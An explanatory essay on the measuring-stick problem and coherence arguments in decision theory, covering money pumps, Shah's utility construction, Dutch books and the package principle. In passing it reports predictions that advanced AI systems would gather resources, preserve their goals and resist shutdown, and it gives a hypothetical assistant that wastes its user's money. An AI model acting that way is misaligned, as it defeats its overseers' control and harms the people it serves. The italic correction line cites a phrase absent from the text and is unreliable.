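# The measuring-stick problem: when money or another resource can measure an agent's utility

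## Preferences, utility and the role of money in coherence arguments

The measuring-stick problem is an open problem in decision theory and the theory of agency about what allows a resource such as money to measure how much an agent values other things. Economists routinely infer how much someone values a thing from the price that person will pay for it. This inference relies on particular features of money. The problem is to state those features and then find a resource that has them in a system where nobody has labelled anything as money. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), posed the problem under this name in May 2022. He was defending coherence arguments, which are arguments that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste something it wants.

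### Preferences and utility functions

In this debate, an agent is whatever makes the choices under study, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a program. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reserves it for entities that can deliberate and act.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent chooses the option with the highest number. The outcomes can be pizza toppings, sums of money, or histories, which are complete records of everything that happens over time, including the agent's own actions. Anyone who claims that an agent has a utility function has to state what the outcomes are, because an agent can have a utility function over histories and none over toppings. Much of the disagreement about coherence arguments comes from people leaving this out.

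A preference is a comparison between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains an agent's choices. Many economists instead derive preferences from the choices themselves and call them revealed preferences. Coherence arguments about unfamiliar systems mostly need the economists' approach, since an observer can watch what a bacterium or a program does but can't ask for its judgement.

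The simplest utility functions only rank options. If an agent can compare any two options in a finite set, and its preferences never form a cycle, then the options can be ordered from worst to best, with ties where the agent is indifferent. Each option's position in that order can serve as its utility. For example, if an agent likes anchovy pizza least, then pepperoni, then mushroom, the utilities 1, 2 and 3 represent its preferences. The utilities 1, 2 and 900 represent them equally well, because the numbers show only the order of the options, not how much more the agent likes one than another.

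If utilities only rank outcomes, we can't use their averages to compare gambles. Suppose one coin toss is between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But we could label the best outcome 10 instead of 5 without changing the ranking. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second toss would look better, even though the agent hasn't changed.

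For differences in utility to be meaningful, we need to measure how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another. The standard method uses lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until they don't care which they get. If the probability of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That makes it 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

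The two scales are related by u′ = 4u + 1, much as Fahrenheit is related to Celsius. A utility function of this kind is unique up to a positive scaling and a shift, which means we can multiply every number by the same positive constant and add the same constant to each, and the result still describes the same agent. Ratios of differences stay the same, so on both scales the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok. But the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask how much utility a holiday has in absolute terms, or whether Cardiff gives one person more utility than it gives another.

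This procedure uses probability to measure utility. We could instead use money, by asking how much the traveller would pay to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and how much to swap Bangkok for Cardiff. The two methods may give different results.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The lottery method takes for granted that people value a lottery at its expected utility, which is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, added up over the prizes. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences have to be like for this to hold. They used four conditions, or axioms:

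- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, this stays true when we mix both with the same chance of some third thing.

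Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to positive scaling and a shift. The agent does not have to compute the function or know that it exists.

Real people break these axioms, and the best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. The person then chooses between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Here many go for the $2,500. Write u for the utility of each sum. The first choice requires

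0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. So no utility function over sums of money fits both choices.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show whether this person loses anything by choosing that way. It is a representation theorem, which links a set of axioms to the existence of a utility function that describes the choices, and it doesn't mention waste or exploitation. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is of the same type, but it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given. Neither theorem gives someone who doesn't care about the axioms a reason to choose differently.

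### Coherence arguments and the money pump

A coherence argument is supposed to supply the reason. It starts from a kind of failure that the agent itself has grounds to avoid, namely a dominated strategy: a way of choosing for which another available way does at least as well in every case and better in some. The conclusion is that an agent which avoids dominated strategies must choose as if it maximised a utility function. (Whether any actual theorem delivers that conclusion in full is a matter of dispute.)

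In Wentworth's example, an agent with an anchovy pizza will pay $1 to upgrade to pepperoni, $1 to upgrade from pepperoni to mushroom, and $1 to upgrade from mushroom to anchovy. After all three trades, it has the pizza it started with and $3 less than if it had refused them. This is a money pump, and the agent can avoid it only if its preferences put the toppings in a consistent order, so that it pays to move up the order and never down. That order is an ordinal utility function, which ranks the toppings without measuring how strongly the agent prefers one to another.

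Some examples of circular preferences are more plausible than the pizza one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic who has offers of a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate to the assistant, because each difference in prestige matters more to them than an extra $500. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. A dean who charges $20 per change of contract can take $60 from the academic by moving them through all three posts and back to the first, and can then repeat the process.

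The obvious defence is to look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers are coming can see where the trades lead and stop early, and Gustafsson accepts that this blocks the simple version of the pump. He also requires, for any money-pump argument worth the name, that the agent knows in advance which offers it will face, since losing money to someone better informed is no sign of bad preferences. But he has a version that survives foresight. Recast with toppings, it goes like this:

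1. The agent holds an anchovy pizza. It may pay a small fee to keep it, and the dealing ends.
2. If it declines, it may swap to mushroom for free, and the dealing ends.
3. If it declines again, it may swap to pepperoni for free or stay with anchovy.

The agent reasons backwards. At the last step it would take pepperoni, which it prefers to anchovy. The second step is therefore a choice between mushroom and pepperoni, and it would take mushroom. That makes the first step a choice between mushroom and anchovy minus a small fee. The agent prefers anchovy to mushroom by enough to cover the fee, so it pays. Its foresight has led it to pay for a pizza it could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

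*(Correction: the sentence just above should end at "straight into the loss"; the clause after it is a drafting slip.)*

### What money contributes

Wentworth says the pizza story depends on two properties of money. Money is additive, so $1 spent on one upgrade and $1 spent on another make $2 spent. It is also monotonic, meaning that the agent is better off with more money if everything else is the same. The agent's three separate payments therefore add up to $3, and monotonicity makes this a loss because the agent ends with the same topping and less money. Wentworth compares money to a literal measuring stick, since lengths laid end to end along a straight line add up and a bigger number means a greater distance.

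Monotonicity is enough to establish that the agent has lost something. Additivity matters when there are several payments to total, or when we want to know how large the loss is. Some versions of the argument have only one payment. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the agent pays one cent for the first swap and nothing for the other two. Gustafsson's version with foresight also has a single payment, and he remarks that it need not be in money, so long as the agent ends up worse off in some respect it cares about and no better off in any other.

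An agent that goes from anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom and back without paying has lost nothing, and perhaps it likes variety. The circle is visible in its preferences even without money, but the payments are what give the agent a reason, by its own standards, to regret the round trip.

The agent doesn't have to want money for its own sake. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. He could have spent every dollar he wastes on saving someone, so having less money is worse for him too.

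### The problem Wentworth posed

Alignment researchers wanted to use coherence arguments to predict how future AI systems would behave. Roughly, the reasoning was that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose dominated strategies, and that a sufficiently advanced AI system won't, so it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser whatever its internal design. From this, people predicted that such a system would pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

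Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but he argues that a powerful machine may still look coherent to humans, who couldn't spot its remaining mistakes. That seems plausible, but it assumes that the humans know what would count as a mistake, and therefore what the machine stands to lose.

A common criticism of coherence arguments was that some utility function fits anything a system does, so calling a system a utility maximiser does not rule out any behaviour. *Coherence Arguments*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, lists Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" from December 2018 and Katja Grace's partial defence of the arguments from March 2021.

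Wentworth replied to that complaint in a post of 25 May 2022, arguing that coherence arguments have content because of the measuring stick. If the outcomes are toppings and more money is better, the agent that spends $3 going in a circle can't be maximising any utility function over toppings. Either its utility function is over something else, such as its history of upgrades, or it doesn't prefer more money given the same topping. More generally, he takes an agent to prefer X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X, and he counts it as incoherent if it could have reached the same state by spending strictly less in every possible world.

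This leaves the questions of what properties a resource needs to play the role of money in the pizza story, and how anyone could find such a resource where nobody has labelled it. Wentworth frames the second question as a programming task: write a program that, given a simulation of a world with strange physics, picks out the resources in it without any built-in assumptions about agents. He had an informal reason to expect that suitable resources exist, since things like money and energy help with a very wide range of goals, but he had not formalized it or written such a program.

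## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

The complaint that Wentworth was answering rests on a short mathematical argument. In a December 2018 post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah showed how to construct, for any rule of behaviour, a utility function that the rule maximises. This works because he treated outcomes as histories, which include the agent's own actions.

### Shah's construction

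Suppose we know an agent's whole rule of behaviour, which machine-learning researchers call its policy. The rule gives one action for every situation the agent could face, where a situation means everything that has happened so far. For a complete history h, let

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the rule gives at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the rule always produces a history with utility 1, however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a higher utility, so no other behaviour can do better. An agent that departs from the rule with probability p has expected utility 1 − p. The rule therefore maximises expected utility, and any rule that ties with it differs from it only in situations that never come up.

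The proof works for any rule. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Its rule is "twitch, whatever has happened", so U is 1 for histories in which it twitches at every step and 0 for all others, and the robot gets the maximum. The same construction works for a rock if we count "stay put" as its action and set U to 1 for histories in which it stays put. The rock also maximises every other utility function, because staying put is its only option.

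Shah argues that to exclude rocks because they don't choose anything, we would need a definition of choosing that covers AI systems but not rocks or thermostats, and the mathematics of utility doesn't contain one.

Shah had in mind a robot more like a random number generator wired to some motors. A commenter on Shah's post worried that the robot might be dangerous, since a broken robot can't twitch and so it might gather resources to protect itself. That would be a fair worry about a robot that planned ahead to maximise its lifetime total of twitches, but Shah's robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. If it breaks down, we assign utility 1 to the history in which it breaks down at exactly that moment.

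### Other functions that fit

Shah's function gives the agent a reward of 1 for each action that matches the rule, and the agent's utility is the total. This works as long as the agent can't affect how long the history lasts. Suppose the robot's battery dies after three twitches, but resting for the first step would charge it for nine. Twitching from the start earns 3, while resting once and then twitching earns 9, so the rule "always twitch" no longer maximises the total. A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out the problem and fixed it by stopping all rewards after the first departure from the rule, so that resting at the start earns nothing.

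Another commenter offered a function that assigns utility to twitching itself. The first twitch is worth 1, the second 1/3, the third 1/9 and so on. All the later twitches together are worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2, so the robot would never give up a twitch now for future ones. It would always twitch and never stop to guard its power supply.

The simplest utility function that fits any behaviour gives every outcome the same number, so every action ties for best. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, includes this possibility when she restates Shah's argument. Shah's own function is more specific, because it fits only one rule of behaviour and counts every departure from it as a loss. But it is no more useful for prediction, since we have to know what the agent does before we can write the function down.

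### What Shah concluded

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't prevent us from fitting a utility function to any behaviour, because most of them concern lotteries. If we only observe an agent bringing about one history rather than others, with no probabilities involved, the axioms require little more than transitivity. We can satisfy this by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

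Shah argued that coherence arguments can't establish that AI systems will have goals, because the twitching robot is as coherent as anything else and has no goals in the ordinary sense. He still thought people probably would build goal-directed systems, but the reasons for expecting this are facts about people and what they want from machines.

Shah made a similar point about the warning that a powerful system with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest wrongly gives 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. That slight error results in a sore toe, not a catastrophe. The warning makes sense for mistakes about what a system is aiming at, so it already assumes that the system has an aim.

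In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept the critique and use it as one step in a broader case against treating expected utility theory as the standard for AI. They note that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising utility. Stronger conclusions, they say, usually need further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions to allow. They suggest looking instead at how developers train AI systems and at what economic competition or evolution would favour. This seems right, although assuming that more of some resource is better is itself a limit on which utility functions to allow.

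### The philosophers' version

Philosophers had found the same problem decades earlier while asking when two options count as the same. Shah later read Dreier's *Rational Preference* (1996) and said it contained basically all the technical content of his post.

Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. Her choices form a cycle only if X, Y and Z are the same options each day. If Y on Monday, when the alternative is X, is a different option from Y on Tuesday, when the alternative is Z, and likewise for X and Z, then she has made three choices among six options and there is no cycle. Philosophers call this way of distinguishing options fine individuation. Dreier concluded that no behaviour could ever reveal intransitive preferences, and that fine individuation threatens to make the axioms trivial.

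We can't ban redescribing outcomes, because sometimes it gives the right answer. In an example associated with the economist Amartya Sen, a guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the choice is between the two apples. Taking the big apple and leaving someone the small one is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving an orange, and the cycle disappears once we include what is left behind in the description of each outcome.

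The philosopher John Broome looked for a way to allow cases like this without allowing everything. His traveller, Maurice, would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. We can rescue him by splitting "home" in two:

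home after turning down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after turning down mountaineering.

Broome lets us treat two outcomes as different only if the difference between them justifies a preference. Cowardice arguably does, so Maurice may count staying home as two different outcomes, depending on whether it is cowardly. But we may not treat outcomes as different just because one choice took place on a Tuesday.

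This condition can rule out a split. Once we split "home", transitivity requires Maurice to prefer staying at home after turning down Rome over staying at home after turning down mountaineering. If he says he doesn't care which, or if nothing could justify that preference, then the split was illegitimate and he is inconsistent after all.

But we can't test any of this by watching him. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between home-having-refused-only-Rome and home-having-refused-only-mountaineering, because offering him both changes what he is refusing. Dreier calls such preferences impractical, and his solution was to ask people whether they had been drawing such fine distinctions. This is sensible with Maurice, but it doesn't help with a system that can't answer, or whose answers we have no reason to trust.

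Broome's condition also needs a standard for which preferences are justified. Those who agree with David Hume that reason doesn't criticise basic desires may say that any difference can justify a preference, and then the condition excludes nothing. Other people can appeal to shared ideas about cowardice and manners. Most of us would say that when the agent trades its way round the pizza toppings, the trades don't make the second anchovy pizza any better than the first. That is a judgement about pizza and people, and we have no similar basis for judging an unfamiliar program. So I think Broome's reply lets us keep using the axioms to judge human choosers, but it doesn't let an observer infer preferences from behaviour.

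### States instead of histories

If defining preferences over histories is too permissive, an obvious alternative is to define them over states of the world at a single moment. Richard Ngo examined this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a post that largely sided with Shah. He replaces the toppings in the pizza money pump with cities, so that an agent pays $50 for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley. The agent may like round trips if its preferences are over histories, but if they are over states, it seems to have wasted $150, provided it could have stayed in San Francisco.

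Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires us to define utility over states, and that doing so leaves out some sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read their book in every year for the next thousand years. No single snapshot of the world would be enough to tell whether this happened, since by the end the records may be missing or false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

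The theorems also don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, so the traveller might have changed its mind between cities. Ngo doesn't put much weight on this for very capable AI systems, because they would have good reason to preserve their goals.

His most damaging argument is that the traveller never returns to the same state. It is older than when it left, it may be sunburned, and it remembers San Jose. Every choice is therefore between new states, so once again no sequence of choices is incoherent. We normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind. But the second offer leads to a different state, in which they have an ice cream and remember refusing one, and the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory.

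We could count only the differences that people find important. Ngo replies that the standard arguments then no longer apply, and that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by his broad argument.

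I find the point about memory convincing but the conclusion too strong. An economist who ignores sunburn when estimating what people will pay for train tickets has made an assumption, but one that could turn out to be wrong, because it leads to predictions about what they will pay.

### What Wentworth and Shah agreed on

Wentworth made roughly this complaint in a comment exchange with Shah, calling the claim "all behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization" (EU is expected utility) "wildly misleading". In his view, a coherence theorem starts from some notion of outcomes, resources and efficiency, and shows what maximising utility would mean under that notion. We can fit every system only by picking a trivial notion, such as one where outcomes are entire histories. With a sensible notion, the theorems have implications for real systems that could be false. His example was a bacterium looking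 for food.

Shah replied that he had been arguing against a very abstract inference, from "this AI system is intelligent" to "this AI system is dangerous" with no other assumptions. He agreed that the phrase was misleading in isolation, but he didn't see how to make his point without something like it. He also agreed that for any particular system it will often be easy to say what counts as a limited resource, and that coherence theorems then have content.

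Wentworth called this a fair answer and said he and Shah basically agreed. He accepted that histories are uninteresting as outcomes, and he didn't much blame Shah for readers missing the qualifications. He still thought many people had come to believe that coherence arguments are harder to apply to real systems than they are.

They agreed that the theorems need an extra assumption about what the agent cares about, but differed mostly on how much it matters that the assumption is extra. It hardly matters to someone studying a bacterium, but for someone predicting the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built yet, the assumption may be most of the argument.

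### Does counterfactual behaviour help?

Wentworth added that the argument from histories doesn't work as well once we know a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. Shah agreed that maximising expected utility isn't vacuous in that case.

I think Shah conceded too much here. His construction starts from the agent's complete rule, which already covers every situation, including those that never arise. If we learn more about the agent's counterfactual behaviour, we just fill in more of U. The construction still works as long as the outcome includes the agent's actions.

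It can fail when they aren't. Suppose we connect Shah's robot to a lamp, so that twitching turns the lamp on and keeping still leaves it off. The robot twitches. We then reverse the wiring, so that twitching leaves the lamp off and keeping still turns it on. The robot twitches again. If the outcome includes the twitch, a function that gives 1 to twitching fits both trials. If the only outcomes are "on" and "off", the first trial requires

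u(on) ≥ u(off),

and the second requires u(off) ≥ u(on). The two utilities must be equal, so we have ruled out every function except the constant one.

To rule that out as well, we need evidence that the robot isn't indifferent, and this is where money comes in. Suppose the robot starts each trial with $1 and each twitch costs it a cent. Let the outcomes be the state of the lamp together with the money left. The robot's choices now require

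u(on, $0.99) ≥ u(off, $1) and u(off, $0.99) ≥ u(on, $1).

If more money is better whichever state the lamp is in, then

u(on, $1) > u(on, $0.99) ≥ u(off, $1) > u(off, $0.99) ≥ u(on, $1),

which is impossible because it makes u(on, $1) greater than itself. No utility function of this kind fits the robot.

The argument needs both of its assumptions. Suppose we keep the assumption about money but count the twitch as part of the outcome again. We can then give the robot 1,000 units of utility for twitching, plus one for each cent it holds. More money is still better, all else equal, but a robot that pays a cent to twitch is maximising its utility. Shah's original function violates the assumption that more money is better, since it gives the same utility to every history that follows the rule, however rich the robot ends up, but a closely related function satisfies it. A measuring stick therefore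 gives coherence arguments content only once we have also said what else the agent may care about.

Excluding actions from the outcome may not be enough either, if the actions leave traces. A worn motor or a stored memory is a record of the twitching, and a utility function could depend on that record. One commenter suggested that Shah consider environment states with no log of what the agent did. Shah asked why we should expect an AI system to have preferences over those states, and commenters in 2026 were still arguing about whether training gives us a reason to expect this.

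### Counting only the utility functions that save words

Perhaps we can accept that some utility function fits any behaviour without calling every system goal-directed. Ronny Fernandez proposed a way to do this in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that the twitching robot perfectly maximises some utility function, but says we should call a system goal-directed only if treating it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour.

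He means efficiency in both effort and length of description. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it's much quicker to ask what we would play if we wanted to win. For length of description, imagine two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the one that scores highest under a function that gives 1 to whatever the twitching actually causes. The second program is far longer and predicts no better, so by this standard the robot isn't goal-directed.

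The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. We can always translate between languages by attaching an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the language changes the comparison by at most a constant. This constant matters little for systems with long and complicated behaviour, but for something as simple as a twitch, it could be larger than the difference we are trying to measure.

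Shah replied that many of his relatives have no better way to model a laptop than as something pursuing a goal, and asked whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. He added that he had proposed something similar himself. The idea was compatible with his post, he said, because he wanted people to argue from goal-directedness rather than from utility maximisation.

The laptop is a good objection to the first kind of efficiency, which depends on what the observer knows. It is a weak objection to the second, because the length of the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on whether Shah's relatives understand it. Another reply to Fernandez seems to me more serious. To find out whether a utility function gives the shortest description of a system, we first have to work out how the system behaves and compare this with what various maximisers would do.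 By then we could have directly answered whatever we wanted to know, such as whether the system will deceive us.

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that we can't uniquely split an agent's policy into a planning algorithm and a reward function, even if we observe the policy in as many environments as we like. For example, an agent that maximises R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R. Preferring short descriptions barely helps, because the two descriptions differ by little more than a couple of minus signs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this work as showing that a preference for simple models can't rule out the hypothesis that people systematically try to frustrate their own preferences. Description length might therefore show that a system is worth modelling as an agent without showing what it wants.

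### Preferences inside the agent

Grace resists the critique in a different way. She agrees that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what we should expect. One of her objections is that coherence arguments might make some behaviour much less likely without making any behaviour impossible, and Shah's construction concerns only what is possible.

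The construction might seem to answer this too, since if every agent is already coherent, none of them is under any pressure to change. Her other objection is meant to block that move. An observer's ability to invent a utility function for an agent doesn't make the agent coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that the agent in fact has. She gives the example of Assistant-Bot, which does the following on its user's behalf:

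1. It buys a gym membership for $5 a week.
2. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes.
3. It takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 a week, can't go to the morning classes, and has less access than they had for $5. We could say that Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence, or that it enjoys agreeing to things. But suppose the mechanism behind its choices actually consists of preferences for the user to have a gym membership, to have a better one, and to have money, and that it weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, and it has a reason to change if it can notice this and is able to.

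Grace expects such changes to be modest. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or to become the robot that twitches for its own sake. After the change, the creature wants much the same things and wastes less in getting them, so she thinks greater coherence usually makes behaviour more goal-directed.

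She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't stopped humans from making inconsistent choices in Allais's problem. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts summary page of which she was the main author, lists what it would take for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely losses have to be big enough to bother with. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than infer that losing money must be good because each of the trades was good.

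I think Grace's objection succeeds against anyone who concludes from Shah's construction that coherence can't affect behaviour. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what an unfamiliar system prefers. She acknowledges that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference, and tries to illustrate the idea with two parked cars. In one, a couple sit happily together. In the other, a couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off when the argument ends.

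This shows that identical behaviour can come from different internal states, and the difference can matter later. But we understand the second car because it contains two people, and we already know what it means for a person to want to swim. Grace tentatively suggests that an unlabelled mechanism might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. To apply that test to the twitching robot, we would first have to decide whether a twitch is an outcome.

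## Additivity: how amounts of the resource combine

"Money adds" can mean that amounts add, which is the property Wentworth named, or that values add, so two purchases together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. The first is a fact about money, while the second is a claim about the buyer that is often false. For example, someone may be glad to buy either of two sofas for $500 but not want both, even though the two prices still add up to $1,000.

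### Which claim the money pump needs

Suppose the pizza agent starts with anchovy and $10, and we watch it pay $1 for each of the three upgrades. Its choices show that it prefers

- pepperoni and $9 to anchovy and $10,
- mushroom and $8 to pepperoni and $9,
- anchovy and $7 to mushroom and $8.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must prefer anchovy and $7 to anchovy and $10, which can't be right if more money is better. The money pump requires only that amounts of money add, so that 10 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 7. It doesn't require the values of those amounts to add, so it still works if the agent minds losing the third dollar far more than the first.

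If we haven't seen the whole round trip, arithmetic alone isn't enough to predict it, and we also need an assumption about the agent. Suppose we have watched the agent make one upgrade a day, starting with $10 each time, and we predict that it would make all three in a row. We are assuming that it will still pay $1 for the last upgrade after paying for the other two. It might not, for instance if it needs $8 to get home. This assumption is weaker than the claim that values add, since the last upgrade only has to remain worth a dollar.

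### Dutch books

Philosophers have mostly argued about adding values in connection with bets. The Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti developed from 1930, is the counterpart for beliefs of the money pump argument for preferences. It measures how strongly someone believes a proposition by the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the person's own prices that loses them money whatever happens. The argument is that people can avoid Dutch books only if their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

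One of these laws is that if two propositions can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. Donald Bamber (2022), in *Rational Degree of Belief Ceases to Be Additive*, illustrates it with someone who is unsure of the capital of Tennessee. To this person, a ticket that pays if the capital is Nashville is worth 70 cents, a ticket on Memphis is worth 10 cents, and a ticket that pays if it is either city is worth 85 cents. They start with a cheque for 85 cents.

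1. They swap the cheque for the "Nashville or Memphis" ticket, since they value the two equally.
2. Their broker replaces this ticket with a Nashville ticket and a Memphis ticket, which together pay exactly the same.
3. They swap the Nashville ticket for a cheque for 70 cents.
4. They swap the Memphis ticket for a cheque for 10 cents.
5. The broker replaces the two cheques with one for 80 cents.

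They have lost 5 cents, no matter where the capital is. If they had valued the joint ticket at 75 cents, the same trades in reverse would have turned 80 cents into 75, so only a price of 80 cents avoids a sure loss.

The argument also needs the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the laws of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that without this result, everyone might be open to sure losses, including people whose prices obey the laws.

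Step 5 relies on the assumption that amounts of money add. Steps 3 and 4 rely on a different assumption, that the believer's price for the Nashville ticket stays the same when the believer also holds a Memphis ticket. The believer priced the Nashville ticket by itself but sells it while holding both.

### The package principle

In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), the philosopher Frederic Schick objected to the assumption that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values, which philosophers now call the package principle. He saw no reason why a consistent person had to follow it. They could price two bets together at something other than the sum of their separate prices, then turn down any combination of offers that would lose them money.

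Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, shows exactly where the gap is. Write V for the value that the believer puts on something. The Dutch book argument needs

V(Nashville) + V(Memphis) = V(both tickets) = V(Nashville-or-Memphis ticket).

The first equality is the package principle. The second is hard to deny, because the pair and the joint ticket pay the same in every case. Someone who values the pair of tickets at 85 cents violates only the package principle, and hasn't given the same thing two different values.

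People violate additivity for ordinary reasons. Armendt imagines having $2 when the bus home costs $1 and a cab costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 on a die landing on 6, or make the same bet on a 5, but he wouldn't take both bets, since he would then have a two-thirds chance of losing all his money and having to walk. In Hájek's example, two prizes, each too small to buy a bus ticket, are worth little separately but a lot together.

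Bets can also interfere with each other even when their prizes don't. Hájek might be confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less likely to win a bet on her mood.

The principle does even worse with infinite collections. In a case that Hájek takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any finite number of them, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from the Garden. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest, but taking all of them gets her expelled, which she wants to avoid above all.

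Schick made the same objection to money pumps. An agent that would pay $1 for any one of the three pizza upgrades isn't necessarily willing to pay for all three. This is a good objection to predicting a loss from the agent's willingness to make each trade separately, but it doesn't apply when we have watched the agent make all three.

An agent might stop partway, refusing the third upgrade because it has only $8 left. Its preferences are then over toppings and money together, and they may be consistent. But if it would refuse even with its $10 restored, because it has already had two upgrades, then it cares about its history, which brings back the problem of utility functions over histories.

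### Two replies

In *Coherence*, Skyrms replies to critics like Schick by separating two ways of combining bets. The physical aggregate of two bets pays out all the goods that either bet pays. The mathematical aggregate pays out, in each possible case, something whose utility is the sum of the utilities of the two payoffs. Values add over mathematical aggregates by definition, but they needn't add over physical ones. For example, a bet that pays a sow and a boar may be worth more than the sum of the values of a bet that pays the sow and a bet that pays the boar. Skyrms compares the failure of physical aggregates to add to the fact that mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol doesn't make two quarts of liquid, which doesn't show that arithmetic is wrong.

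He says the Dutch book argument needs only the mathematical kind. In his reading of Ramsey, the cunning bettor is just a dramatic device, and the real fault is valuing the same betting arrangement differently under different descriptions.

This reply requires us to know the utilities already. Skyrms would measure them with lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Hájek notes that if we get utilities in the usual way, from a representation theorem, the same theorem gives us degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, so the Dutch book argument adds little. The difficulty is worse for the measuring-stick problem, because we wanted to use payments to find out an agent's utilities, and we can't construct a mathematical aggregate until we know them.

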